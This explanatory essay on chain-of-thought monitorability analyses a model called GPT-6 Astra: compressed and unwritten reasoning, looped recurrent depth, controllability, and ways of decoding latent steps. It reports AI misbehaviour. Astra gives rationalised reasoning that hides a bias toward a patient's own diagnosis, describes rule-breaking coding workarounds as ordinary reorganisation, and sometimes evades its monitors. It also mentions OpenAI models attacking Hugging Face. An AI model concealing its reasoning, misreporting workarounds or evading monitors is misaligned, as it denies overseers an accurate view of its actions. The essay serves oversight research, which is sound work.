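OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

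In other tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was no shorter. When the prompt included a patient's own diagnosis, Astra's answers shifted toward it, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol more openly called its own a way around the rules. Both descriptions are in readable English, so translating the reasoning would not make Astra easier to monitor.

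Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute tested it on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and estimated that its time horizon, the length of problem it can solve half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's tests also showed a large increase in what Astra could do with reasoning switched off, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room for working in the reply.

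The institute also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, and that more of its phrases had unclear meanings. The institute could generally understand the text and expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense with more context. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning became less legible in the later stages of long tasks. The writing resembles shorthand more than a private code, but the comparison doesn't show whether a length penalty made it denser.

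Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. This ability, which OpenAI calls controllability, increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. It could make training more likely to produce denser writing, because training can only reinforce styles that the model sometimes uses. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra.

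When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better at this in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. It is hard to prove that Astra can't do this, because a test can miss a method its designers didn't think of. But unrelated text doesn't have to contain hidden reasoning. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The answer was a name, which takes little reasoning to recall, so Astra probably had no reasoning to hide in the description.

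### Why OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. He gives three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better initial training lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

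His list does not include a length penalty. The last reason on it would shorten reasoning chains even without a penalty, though a penalty would add to the effect by rewarding the model for leaving out whatever it no longer needs to write.

In its November study of what affects monitorability, OpenAI also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The study linked better prediction to unwritten reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. It measured these abilities instead of monitorability itself, and OpenAI calls them imperfect substitutes.

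OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens", which the company presents as a saving for customers. The models could be using fewer tokens because they word things more densely, make fewer mistakes or leave more of their reasoning unwritten. A better translator would help readers only with the denser wording.

### Recurrent depth

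Two days before Astra's release, The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth. Recurrent depth, also called looping, means that a model runs each token through the same layers more than once before it writes anything.

Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, explains that looped models appeal commercially because reusing layers gets more performance from a model of a given size. He cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Astra does, so Kahn is wrong that its only readable output is its final answer. The loops add unwritten steps before each token, while the text still carries results from one token to later ones.

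The earlier formula gives the length of a chain as $L = \max(I/d,\, S)$. Greater depth lowers $S$, the number of passes needed, because each pass does more. Greater depth can also lower $I$, because the model doesn't have to write down a result that it computes and uses within one pass. The density $d$ does not have to change.

The invented task had 6,000 bits to write at 3 bits per token and needed 1,800 passes, so its chain took 2,000 tokens. If deeper passes halved both the bits to write and the number of passes, the chain would take 1,000 tokens. That would save 1,000 tokens, five times as many as raising the density to 4 bits per token did, and the model wouldn't have to learn a new way of writing. Even if the remaining text were perfect English, a reader would lose half the intermediate results and couldn't recover them by translating the text.

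A length penalty also doesn't count the computation used in the loops, because it counts only tokens. If each pass takes twice the computation and the chain is half as long, the total computation stays about the same, but the penalty falls by half. The developer usually decides how many loops to run, but the penalty still rewards the model for doing as much of its work as possible inside them.

### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

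The report alarmed many AI safety researchers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that chains of thought had helped investigators reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

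Several experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard for monitorability.

Pachocki replied on X that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post. Pachocki has promised to share more about the architecture.

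| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's published tests |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without layer counts |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the technique to keep reasoning legible | Kahn's account of what OpenAI researchers said |
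| Recurrent depth caused the fall in monitorability | No published evidence; Pachocki says the trend has other causes |

If Kahn's account is accurate, the researchers effectively confirmed that Astra uses the technique, but this doesn't show that the technique caused the fall in monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater controllability. It has not published a comparison of Astra with and without loops, which would directly test how much the loops contribute to Astra's unwritten reasoning.

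Outsiders also can't work out Astra's depth from Pachocki's factor of two, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's. Even within that limit, a model could leave much more of its reasoning unwritten than GPT-4 did. Comparisons of open models suggest that about 30% more layers is enough to double a model's time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. The researchers who made the estimate aren't confident in the exact figure, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

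Developers may be able to add loops after most of the training is done. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, was trained with an average of 32 loops and can use 64 when answering. But other looped models become unreliable when they run more loops than they were trained with, and Loopie, a larger model from 2026, uses only two, so it is unclear whether hundreds of loops would be practical in a leading model.

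Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compare architectures by how much step-by-step reasoning they allow without text. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much their architectures allow. If OpenAI published this figure for Astra, outsiders could check Pachocki's assurance without OpenAI releasing the model.

### Decoding the unwritten steps

Some latent reasoning can be turned back into words. A model trained with a varying number of loops must be able to produce a token after any of them, so researchers can stop it after each loop and see which token it would have written. This is like the logit lens that Fang and Marks used on reasoning in ROT-13, except that training has prepared the model's intermediate states to be read this way.

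A study of Huginn published in February 2026 found that its intermediate states could be decoded like this, and a separate short project found much the same. A researcher who worked on the first study had assumed that loops make a model easier to interpret, because having to be ready to write at any point might keep its internal states closer to language.

Another researcher tried the method on Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model. For more than 95% of tokens, every loop gave the same output. A monitor could concentrate on the few tokens that changed between loops. But many of the changes affected only the phrasing, and a changed token doesn't show what caused the change.

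The method also recovers only one token at a time, whereas a chain of thought can set out a plan over several sentences. If a model compared two plans in a single pass, the readout might show only the first word of each. The words also may not reflect everything the model computed, since it can use information in its internal states that doesn't affect the next token.

These were small models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can't try the method on Astra because they have no access to its internal states. OpenAI could try it. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained on a network's internal states. Such a monitor might detect a plan to cheat without translating it, but developers would still need reliable examples of cheating to train the monitor.
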